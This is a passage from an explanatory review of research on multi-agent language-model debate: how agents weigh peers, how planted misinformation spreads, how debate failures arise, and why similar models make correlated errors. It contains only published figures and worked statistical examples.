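The way a peer was described also affected how much weight the models gave it. Batra and colleagues introduced a peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong raised m by 0.56 in Qwen, 0.88 in Llama and 1.91 in Gemma. Changing the status had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama but raised m by 0.79 in Gemma. All three models gave a professor with a poor record less weight than a peer with no description.

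A system could use this by telling agents how reliable their peers have been. But the models could not check the stated record, so a record that overstated a peer's reliability would give that peer's errors more influence.

### What a transcript can reveal

An agent's explanation of its new answer in a debate transcript may not show why it changed its mind. If the answer was already likely before the explanation began, the explanation may be a justification written afterwards. In the recorded concert problem, the agent that abandoned its answer of 40 wrote that the other solution was incorrect, then repeated that solution's faulty calculation.

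The text is still useful for checking whether an argument holds, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on when the agent settled on its conclusion. The text is weaker evidence of what caused a change. To establish the cause, a researcher can rerun the turn with a message removed or relabelled, as Batra and colleagues did.

These results come from three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters and one form of debate. Even in this setting, between a third and a half of the changes could not be predicted in advance, so the agent's own reasoning may have determined them. Larger models that reason at length before answering could depend more on that reasoning.

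### Honest agents with a false source

An agent can also bring in an error from outside, for example from a web page. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which every agent tried to answer correctly but some had read a false passage. The debates used Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from WinoGrande, which asks which of two candidates fits a gap in a sentence; ETHICS, which asks whether everyday behaviour is morally acceptable; and Complex Web Questions, which require several facts.

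A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Filler and irrelevant passages lowered it by at most 6 points, with one exception, so the falsehood caused the larger drop, not the extra text. Rewriting the false passage as a rumour, a hoax or propaganda made little difference.

For the debates, Becker and colleagues selected passages that both GLM and GPT-OSS, two of the three models they tested, had judged to be misleading. On ETHICS, these passages lowered a single agent's score by 57 to 81 points, compared with 27 to 43 for all passages. The debates therefore show what happens with unusually effective misinformation.

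Three agents spoke in a fixed order for up to five turns, and between zero and three of them had read the passage containing the falsehood. The baseline was a vote among three independent samples, with the same number given the passage. Without this match, debate can look robust only because most agents never saw the falsehood.

A small calculation shows how much such a majority protects the vote. Suppose that an agent is right 80 percent of the time without the passage and 20 percent of the time with it. If one of three independent voters has read it, the majority is right with a probability of

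0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 70.4 percent.

With two misinformed voters, the figure falls to 29.6 percent. The informed voters win without discussion in the first case, but the vote leaves much room for improvement in the second.

In the experiments, debate with one misinformed agent was never significantly better than a vote exposed to the same misinformation. On ETHICS, debate was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when the agents voted at the end. Discussion gave the misinformed agent a chance to persuade peers who would otherwise have outvoted it.

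With two or three misinformed agents, debate beat a vote over independent samples by up to 24 points, or up to 29 under a consensus rule. GLM and GPT-OSS improved on all three tests. Llama improved on ETHICS, and on Complex Web Questions when all three agents were misinformed, but it scored 7 points below the vote on WinoGrande. Debate let agents revise their answers and independent sampling did not, so revision alone may explain part of the gain.

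When all three agents were misinformed by the passage, debate still scored 16 to 45 points below a single answer from an agent that had not read it. When no agent was misinformed, debate and voting were about equally accurate, but debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question and voting used 900 to 4,800.

### Frequent dissent and the last word

The false answers spread even though they were not especially convincing. Becker and colleagues measured how often an uninformed agent that disagreed with a peer held that peer's answer one turn later. After the first turn, uninformed agents adopted a misinformed peer's answer less often than an uninformed peer's. After the second turn, there was no difference. Part of the early gap arises because an uninformed peer that disagrees is usually right.

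The misinformed agent had more influence overall because it disagreed more often. In the first turn, it disagreed with a given peer in 50 to 93 percent of cases, while uninformed agents disagreed with one another in 7 to 39 percent. Suppose that a reader who disagrees switches 25 percent of the time, whoever the peer is. If the misinformed agent disagrees with each of two peers 70 percent of the time, it causes

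2 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.35

switches per debate. An uninformed agent that disagrees 20 percent of the time causes 0.10. The measured numbers were 0.17 to 0.53 switches towards the misinformed agent's answer and 0.03 to 0.15 towards another peer's.

Speaking order also mattered. Peers adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62 percent of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17 percent when it spoke first. The last speaker's message is the one the others have read most recently when they answer again.

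Under the consensus rule in these experiments, the last speaker's final answer became the group's answer, so a misinformed agent speaking last could decide the result without persuading anyone. With one misinformed agent, voting therefore beat consensus by 6 to 13 points on ETHICS for all three models and on WinoGrande for GPT-OSS. When all three agents were misinformed, consensus matched voting or beat it by up to 9 points.

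True information sometimes spread more than false information. On WinoGrande, giving one agent a correct passage produced 48 to 81 percent of the improvement from giving one to all three, while giving one agent a false passage caused only 25 to 28 percent of the corresponding loss. The difference was smaller on Complex Web Questions, and with GLM there was no difference on that dataset.

But correct majorities usually failed to convince the agents they outvoted. In debates among five agents on WinoGrande, only 10 to 36 percent of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one.

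### What goes wrong in failed debates

If harmful flips were the main problem, most failed debates would contain an agent that had been right and gave way. Li and colleagues sorted 100 failed debates by hand and found something else:

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents reinforce one another's wrong assumptions ("collective delusion") | 65% |
| A right answer appears, but the final selection misses it | 17% |
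| A right agent conforms to a wrong consensus, or the discussion deteriorates through repetition or changes of format | 18% together |

Li and colleagues give no separate figures for the last two types, but conformity accounts for at most 18 of the 100 cases. In most failures, the agents supported a mistake they already shared.

The count doesn't measure how many of these failures debate caused. If all the agents start with the same wrong answer, a vote fails too. Debate caused a failure only where a vote on the first answers would have been right. A sample of failures also can't be used to estimate how often debate corrected a wrong result. The categories depend on judgement, since an agent that accepts a peer's false assumption could count as either deluded or conforming.

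Failed debates also tend to be long. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), debates that reached consensus after one round were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for longer ones. The longer debates produced 89 percent of all wrong answers, but also 61 percent of all right ones. Easy questions settle quickly, so the comparison doesn't prove that extra rounds caused the errors. A long disagreement is still a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

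### Errors when agents divide the work

Errors spread differently when agents each handle part of a larger task, such as fixing software or browsing the web. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of coordinating several agents, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The agents worked independently, reported to a coordinator, exchanged messages with one another, or both reported to a coordinator and exchanged messages.

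Agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while agents with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. These figures concern errors in the recorded steps of the work, not the rate of wrong final results. The independent agents never read one another's messages, so the larger figure reflects mistakes that reached the final output because nobody checked them, not agents persuading one another.

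The probabilities in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) show how checking helps. If n agents handle separate subtasks, each fails with probability p, and a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, the whole task fails with a probability of

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

If errors are independent and any uncaught error spoils the result, a task with four subtasks and a 5 percent risk of error on each fails 18.5 percent of the time without checks. A coordinator that catches three in four errors reduces this to 4.9 percent. Under the same assumptions, the failure rate with n agents is at most n times that of a single agent, so a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents if it referred to final failures.

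In a debate, all agents answer the same question, and the group can still be right if one of them is wrong, so the figures from Kim and colleagues don't apply to debates about exam questions. They become more relevant if all the other agents use one agent's finding, such as a number from a database, in their calculations.

Even for divided work, the best arrangement depended on the task. Central coordination improved performance on financial analysis by 81 percent relative to a single agent, and direct exchange improved web browsing by 9 percent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every multi-agent arrangement did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

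### Warning agents about their sources

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt warning agents that the additional information might be unreliable. Becker and colleagues found that when all three agents had read the false passage, this warning raised accuracy significantly in eight of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18 points with voting and 28 with consensus. The exception was Llama on Complex Web Questions.

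When only one agent was misinformed, the warning helped less because the majority often won anyway. The warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on WinoGrande, and on ETHICS for GPT-OSS.

A warning could also make agents distrust correct information. When the passage was true or absent, accuracy under voting changed by −6 to +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Each test had at most 183 questions, so a small loss of accuracy remains possible.

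The sentence warned agents about the passage, not about the other agents' messages. It may stop an error from entering the debate, but the experiment doesn't show whether a similar warning about peers would keep agents from changing correct answers to wrong ones. Agents that distrusted their peers in general would also reject corrections.

Becker and colleagues tried a second remedy, a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed 2 to 25 percent of final answers but never improved accuracy. On ETHICS, it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama and 8 for GLM. They attribute the failure to timing, since the agents had already stated their solutions when they received the list. The warning, by contrast, was in the prompt from the start.

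### Masking doubtful messages

Instead of warning readers, a program can remove suspicious messages before anyone reads them. Tian and colleagues justify this with a simple model of a debate. An agent that reads E wrong messages answers correctly with probability

e^(−αE),

where a larger α means that each wrong message does more harm. Let each of N agents be right with probability p in the first round, independently of the others. If every agent reads all N answers, including its own, its average accuracy in the second round is

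(p + (1 − p)e^(−α))ᴺ.

If three agents are each right with probability p = 0.7, a vote on their first answers is right 78.4 percent of the time. When α is 0.2, one wrong message lowers an agent's chance of being right from 100 to 82 percent. After the discussion, an agent is right 84.6 percent of the time and the vote 90.2 percent. When α is 0.5, one wrong message lowers the chance to 61 percent. An agent is then right 68.6 percent of the time after the discussion and the vote 69.4 percent, so the group does worse than if it had voted on its first answers.

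In this model, removing wrong messages always helps. But the model is too optimistic, because it assumes that an agent that reads no wrong messages is certain to be right. If all three first answers are wrong and a perfect filter removes them, the agent has nothing to read and must solve the problem alone, as it did in the first round.

Tian and colleagues tested two filters in debates among three agents with two rounds. In the first, agents labelled each message as right, wrong or uncertain, and the program removed those they rejected. The second used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text, and kept only the message with the lowest value. The results varied with the model and the test:

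| Model and test | Vote among six samples | Ordinary debate | Agents judge messages | Lowest perplexity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 83.6% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 88.8% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 44.4% | 38.6% | 37.0% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MMLU-Pro | 41.4% | 34.2% | 35.0% | 37.0% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 97.4% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.6% |

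The largest gain outside this table came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, where the perplexity filter raised debate's accuracy by 9 points to 80.2 percent, still below the 82.0 percent from a vote among six samples. Most other differences were only a few points, and the standard deviations were often as large. Masking sometimes recovered some of the accuracy lost in discussion, but it rarely made debate better than voting.

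The filters also differ in token use. Having agents judge the messages generally used 13 to 41 percent more tokens than ordinary debate because they had to read everything again. Keeping only one message used about 30 percent fewer tokens, but if that message is wrong, every agent sees the mistake and none of the correct solutions. With QwQ-32B on MATH, the perplexity filter lowered accuracy from 79.2 to 75.0 percent.

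Deleting a message from the prompt removes it completely, but blocking access to it inside the model may not. When Batra and colleagues prevented all the attention layers from reading peer messages, the messages had no effect in Llama and Gemma but kept 20 percent of their effect in Qwen3.5-9B. Most of Qwen's layers carry information forward in a running summary of the text, and the block doesn't remove the messages from that summary.

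Filtering also depends on the agents' ability to recognise mistakes. Agents running on Qwen2.5-7B identified all the wrong messages on 71 percent of GSM8K questions, 40 percent of MATH questions and 7 percent of MMLU-Pro questions. Copies of the same model wrote the messages, so the gaps in knowledge that caused a mistake could also keep the judging agent from noticing it.

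## Why similar models make the same mistakes

Agents can make the same mistake before they exchange any messages, as when three copies of a model all take 20 percent off 48 in the concert problem. The more often this happens, the less a group gains from adding members.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published his theorem on majority decisions in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two answers, that each voter is right with the same probability p, and that they err independently. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100 percent if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below it.

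As in earlier examples, three independent voters who are each right 70 percent of the time reach 78.4 percent by majority. Now suppose that in half of all cases, the three voters copy a single draw instead of deciding separately. The vote is then no better than one voter in those cases, and its overall accuracy is

0.5 × 78.4 + 0.5 × 70 = 74.2 percent.

Nine such voters reach 80.1 percent instead of 90.1. No number of them can exceed 85 percent, because the copied half stays at 70.

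The error correlation ρ expresses this dependence as a number. If two voters are each wrong with probability e, it is

ρ = (P(both wrong) − e²) / (e(1 − e)).

In the example, e is 0.3 and both voters are wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.195, so ρ is 0.105/0.21, or 0.5.

Copies of a language model can make correlated errors even when they answer each question independently. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 45 percent of the time on the other half, for an average of 70 percent. Its copies all do badly on the same half, so the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.30 over the whole set. Adding copies makes the majority more likely to give the model's usual answer, even on questions where that answer is wrong. A majority vote is right 70.9 percent of the time with three copies but only 68.9 percent with nine, and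 would approach 50 percent with a very large group.

### The effective number of agents

Suppose that N agents each estimate a quantity, that each error has variance σ², and that every two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error consists of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by N²:

(Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N² = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

The average of M independent errors has the variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents that Nguyen and colleagues used in their theory of group size,

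M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it:

| Error correlation ρ | 3 agents | 10 agents | 30 agents | Ceiling 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.36 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula is exact for the variance of an average but only a rough guide to votes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all of them are wrong together. The accuracy of a vote isn't determined either. In all three of the following patterns, each of three voters is right 70 percent of the time and ρ is 0.5, so the effective number is 1.5:

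| How errors occur | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters copy one draw half the time | 52.2% | 22.0% | 9.4% | 16.4% | 74.2% |
| Voters err alone or all together | 49.0% | 31.5% | 0% | 19.5% | 80.5% |
| Voters err in twos or all together | 59.5% | 0% | 31.5% | 9.0% | 59.5% |

In the second pattern, the vote does better than one among independent voters, and in the third it does worse than a single voter.

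### The same question or the same answer

The correlation ρ measures whether agents are wrong on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question, agents that are wrong must give the same answer. On the concert problem, if three agents answered 38, 42 and 57.6, all three would be wrong, but they would still have a disagreement to debate, which they wouldn't if they all answered 38.

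Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, separates the two effects. Each question gets a random difficulty, which makes errors coincide, and an agent that errs gives one particular tempting answer with probability s. If a is the agents' average accuracy and k = 1/ρ − 1, all M agents agree on the tempting answer with probability

sᴹ × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), with j running from 0 to M − 1.

The product is the probability that all M agents are wrong. For three agents with a = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, it is 15 percent. If wrong agents always give the tempting answer, all three agree on a wrong answer 15 percent of the time. If they give it half the time, that rate falls to 1.9 percent, although all three are still wrong on 15 percent of questions.

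Liu had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each answer alone, and measured how often all four agreed on the same wrong answer. This happened on none of 60 AIME problems, 0.4 percent of 500 MATH problems and 4.0 percent of a set of olympiad problems. On the science questions of GPQA, the rate was 3.0 percent. Some of those errors came from a shared convention, such as giving a thermochemical quantity in the default textbook unit.

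On MMLU-Pro the rate reached 14.3 percent. Liu attributes this to the multiple-choice format, which leaves few wrong answers to choose from. That can't be the full explanation, because GPQA offers fewer options and had a much lower rate. The panel's accuracy was also low for models of this strength, at 37 percent on GPQA and 46 percent on MMLU-Pro, so a fault in the set-up may have contributed.

When models do fail on mathematics, their wrong answers often coincide. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. On 53 percent of the MATH questions that several models got wrong, those models gave the same wrong answer. The researchers also drew 200 answers per problem from each model and looked at the problems where its most common answer was wrong. That answer made up 65 to 87 percent of the wrong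 responses on MATH and 20 to 63 percent on AIME. Liu's low rates are consistent with this because they count all questions, and strong models solve most of MATH.

### Agreement among wrong answers

The largest comparison covers more than 350 models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same option. This leaves out questions on which the models agree because both are right. The data came from two public leaderboards:

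| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong options were picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly all pairs agreed more often than chance would suggest. But the random baseline is low because it treats all wrong options as equally likely, while exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and some attract more answers than others. If 75 percent of wrong answers fall on one option and the other two get 15 and 10 percent, two models that err independently will agree about 60 percent of the time when both are wrong. The Helm figure could therefore mean that each question has one attractive mistake, like 38 in the concert problem. The effect on a group of agents is the same whatever makes the option attractive.

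A regression then related how often two models agreed to the characteristics of the pair. Models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points more often on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, where the architectures are known. After accounting for company and architecture, pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often on Helm and 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

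For no known reason, some pairs of models almost always chose the same answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

In a third data set, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with their own. More accurate models again had more strongly correlated errors, but being from the same company had no significant effect.

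Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion about accuracy with a different measure. It compares how often two models agree, c_obs, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would, c_exp:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Two models that are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions would agree by chance on 65.3 percent of them. Both would be right on 64 percent and pick the same wrong option on 1.3 percent. If they actually agree 75 percent of the time, κ is 0.28. The published version uses the probability a model gives each option instead of only its final choice.

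Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. So although replacing weak agents with strong ones reduces the number of errors, a larger share of the remaining errors may be common to all the agents.

### Forecasts and rough estimates

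In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the probability of events in 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average.

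At a correlation of 0.77, three models count as 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives a figure of about 1.3, which is the upper limit for any number of such models.

The correlation overstates how far the models share misjudgements, because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. For example, two forecasters who know nothing might independently choose random probabilities around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the events happen, their errors will still have a correlation of 0.86. Averaging more forecasts can't remove this part of the error, so the effective number is still useful, but a correlation of 0.77 alone doesn't show that the models reason alike. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is a more direct sign of shared misjudgement.

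Questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate allow a cleaner test, because an answer can be too high or too low by any amount. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters for *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into the model's average error on that question and the single answer's deviation from that average.

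Each question's average error accounted for about 91 percent of the variance. Agents in the same team deviated from that average almost independently, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, as in the example of copies that answer independently but find the same questions hard. Thirty answers from one model were equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be equivalent to 1.65.

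Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the typical error by 1.7 percent. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. All 15 models also tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. This tendency explained only about a sixth of the shared error, and the models' errors remained strongly correlated after the researchers removed it.

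### Models from 2026

Chen's June 2026 comparison covers some newer models. A pool of 15, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average error correlation of 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. By the formula, the 15 models are equivalent to 2.0 independent models on the easier tests and 2.4 on MMLU-Pro.

Choosing models from different developers lowers the correlation only slightly. The table shows results from Liu, from Chen, and from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who had open models judge whether claims were true:

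| Models and task | Same model | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models, including three sizes of Qwen, on reasoning tests | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 15 models, mix of easier tests | not given | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| The same 15 models, MMLU-Pro | not given | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 15 open models, true or false claims | not given | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The last row uses verdicts that a simple classifier read from the models' internal activity, not their written answers. Gorbett and colleagues also show why such a reduction may change little. Two models accept the same false claim with probability

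p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims. If both rates are 20 percent, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. If the partner from another family is wrong 26 percent of the time, the rate is back at 9.8 percent. In their measurements, shared errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one kind of classifier and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

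Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, on 330 MATH problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 percent), about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Chen interprets this as a sign of failures that pairwise correlations can't capture.

The grading may be at fault instead. In Liu's experiment, Qwen3-235B alone solved 493 of the 500 problems in the same test at least once in twelve attempts. A single model could therefore solve at least ten of Chen's 17 problems. Chen had already corrected one grading fault that had made the models' measured accuracy wrong by five points on average.

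Two studies from late 2026 found even closer agreement in narrow fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although for 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model was right.

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite guess how strongly each variable in a data set influences an outcome. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.96 to 0.99, based on only 34 guesses per model. The models all appear to have confused a variable's effect when the other variables stay fixed with its overall association with the outcome. Removing the errors that followed the difference between the two lowered the correlations on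 the real data sets, but they remained high on an artificial one with randomised values.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Agents can fail together because a question is hard for all of them, rather than because their models are similar. But difficulty alone would spread their answers across the wrong options. For the question to explain why they choose the same wrong option, it must also make that option tempting.

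A wrong answer key has a stronger effect. If two models both give the right answer, they are marked as making the same mistake, and this happens more often the more accurate they are. Suppose that models err independently on four-option questions, that their errors are spread evenly among the wrong options, and that the key is wrong on 3 percent of the questions. Two models that truly answer 60 percent of the questions correctly will agree on 36 percent of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that answer 90 percent correctly, the figure is 73 percent, because most of the questions where both are marked wrong are mislabelled. A few bad labels could therefore produce the finding that better models make more similar mistakes.

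Several results suggest that labelling errors and question difficulty don't fully explain why models make the same mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 percent of their questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing these changed the models' shared error by only 5.3 percent. Gorbett and colleagues found that correlations between the models' verdicts were slightly higher on curated statements with almost no labelling errors (0.28) than on the data set with the most labelling errors (0.24). Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models had answered them correctly and found that similarity between models was nearly constant across the groups, rising slightly on the hardest questions. None of these studies repeated the leaderboard comparisons with a corrected answer key, so the size of the accuracy effect remains uncertain.

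### Common text, common tuning and copied output

Developers train their models on large parts of the same public internet, so the models may learn the same misconceptions. Spiro offers indirect evidence. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated much the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across topics. The forecasters and the models may have absorbed the same public discussion. But the evidence is weak because the comparison covers only five topics, and the outcomes are again used to calculate both the human and the model errors.

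Shared facts can't be the only cause. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was right, yet some models agreed much more often than chance would predict, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scale corrects for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared tendency to pick B wouldn't produce this result. The models must have reacted similarly to particular strings, perhaps to a capital C in them. The researchers attribute this to similar architectures and learned tendencies, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

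The evidence for tuning is more specific. Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it further on instructions and example answers. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 7B with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B before and after this step. Falcon's similarity (κ) to Llama rose from 0.04 to 0.17, and its similarity to Mistral rose from 0.02 to 0.16. Similar instruction data could explain the rise. But tuning can also make a model more accurate or more certain of one option, and either change could raise κ without any shared data.

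Architecture seems to matter less. Falcon3 comes in two versions, one built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, and one built on Mamba, a different design. Before tuning, the two versions were more similar to each other (0.06) than the transformer version was to Llama or Mistral, which are also transformers. After tuning, the two versions had a similarity of 0.11, but the transformer version was more similar to Llama or Mistral than to the Mamba version.

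Training one model on another's output would pass on the other model's mistakes directly. This could explain the shared mistakes of pairs like text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, but so could a common base model. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to exclude such cases, but a developer can also train on a competitor's output. To distinguish this cause from training on the same text, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without another model's answers and compare their errors, which none of these studies did.

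## How discussion turns several agents into one voice

Copies of one model share many mistakes even before discussion. Discussion then removes most of their remaining differences, whichever answer they settle on. A group can therefore be wrong about as often as before but harder to correct, because no dissenting answer remains to indicate a possible error.

### More agreement, hardly more accuracy

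Batra and colleagues measured both effects in debates among three copies of a model with three rounds of revision. They compared the final majority with a vote on the first answers, and wrong unanimity after debate with wrong unanimity in the reflection control:

| Model | Accuracy, first vote | Accuracy, after debate | Wrong unanimity, reflection | Wrong unanimity, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
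| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.0% | 89.2% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3% | 77.8% | 11.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | not given | 1.2 points higher | not given | 3.6 points higher |

Accuracy rose by about one point for Qwen and Gemma, and Llama's gain could be due to chance. Unanimous wrong answers rose by 3.1 to 7.4 points. These figures cover only questions on which every agent gave a readable answer at both the start and the end. Including the other questions increased debate's lead over the first vote to about three points, but only because unreadable answers, which counted as wrong, were most common in the first round.

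Llama's average accuracy combines a rise from 73.9 to 78.1 percent on safety questions with a fall from 75.7 to 71.6 percent on knowledge questions. On the knowledge questions, the rate of unanimous wrong answers was 22.9 percent after debate and 11.0 percent after reflection.

Agents can agree unanimously on wrong answers more often without the group becoming less accurate. If two agents share a wrong answer and the third is right, the majority vote is already wrong. If the third agent then switches to their answer, the result stays the same, but a reader now sees all three agents agreeing. When the first majority was wrong, both Qwen and Llama groups ended unanimous on that same answer 76 percent of the time after debate, compared with 54 percent for Qwen and 43 percent for Llama after reflection.

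Agents also converged on questions that have no agreed answer. With Qwen, debate raised unanimity by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 points on public policy, compared with reflection. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues warn in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* that in such fields consensus and majority votes can hide premature convergence or the dominance of one agent.

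### Twelve rounds of discussion

Batra and colleagues also let the agents continue for twelve rounds on 600 questions. Where the first answers had differed, the three models gave these ranges at the end:

| After twelve rounds | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups | 94–99% | 35–37% |
| Effective number of agents | 1.02–1.07 | 1.70–2.10 |
| Error correlation ρ implied by that number | 0.90–0.97 | 0.21–0.38 |
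| Wrong unanimity | 40–57% | 9–21% |

The last row is imprecise because it is based on about 45 questions per model. It also covers only questions that had divided the agents, which tend to be hard. Across all the questions in Qwen's run, the agents all agreed on a wrong answer 13.7 percent of the time after debate and 8.8 percent after reflection.

Most of the change came early. After the first turn of discussion, between 70 and 90 percent of the debating groups never changed an answer. From the sixth turn to the eleventh, their results shifted by only half a percentage point while the agents wrote about eight million tokens. Qwen's answers grew by an average of 224 characters between the first and eleventh turns of debate, but shrank by 69 in the reflection control.

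### How a majority draws in the rest

When groups that began with a two-to-one split became unanimous, they settled on the majority's first answer in 76 percent of cases for Qwen, 73 percent for Llama and 83 percent for Gemma. These split groups became unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often with debate as with reflection.

For Qwen and Gemma, a wrong initial majority influenced the final answer about as much as a right one. The initial majority was the source of 76 percent of Qwen's correct final answers and 76 percent of its wrong ones. For Gemma, the 82 and 84 percent figures were also close. Llama was the exception, at 64 percent of correct final answers and 80 percent of wrong ones.

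These shares help explain why the vote gains so little. Suppose 100 split groups become unanimous, 60 on the right answer and 40 on a wrong one. If 24 percent of each kind overturned their majority, as with Qwen, about 14 groups would move to the right answer and at most 10 would lose it. The vote would then gain about five correct answers per 100 split groups, and the gain across all questions would be smaller because most questions never split the group.

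In 2024, Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, had already given a mathematical reason for this pull. They treat a model as if it first inferred an underlying idea, which they call a concept, and then wrote an answer that fits it. For a question x and messages z₁, …, zₙ, the weight of a concept θ is proportional to

P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ).

Each message multiplies a concept's weight by the probability that the concept would have produced that message. Suppose the question alone favours the right concept over a wrong one by 20 to 1, and each message arguing for the wrong concept is 1.5 times as probable under the wrong concept as under the right one. Seven such messages multiply the wrong concept's odds by about 17 and eight by about 26, so the eighth makes the wrong concept more probable than the right one.

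Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar messages grows, a single concept comes to determine the next answer, and the question loses its influence. They also prove that in a large enough group of identical agents, the leading concept almost never changes from one round to the next. The group's expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception.

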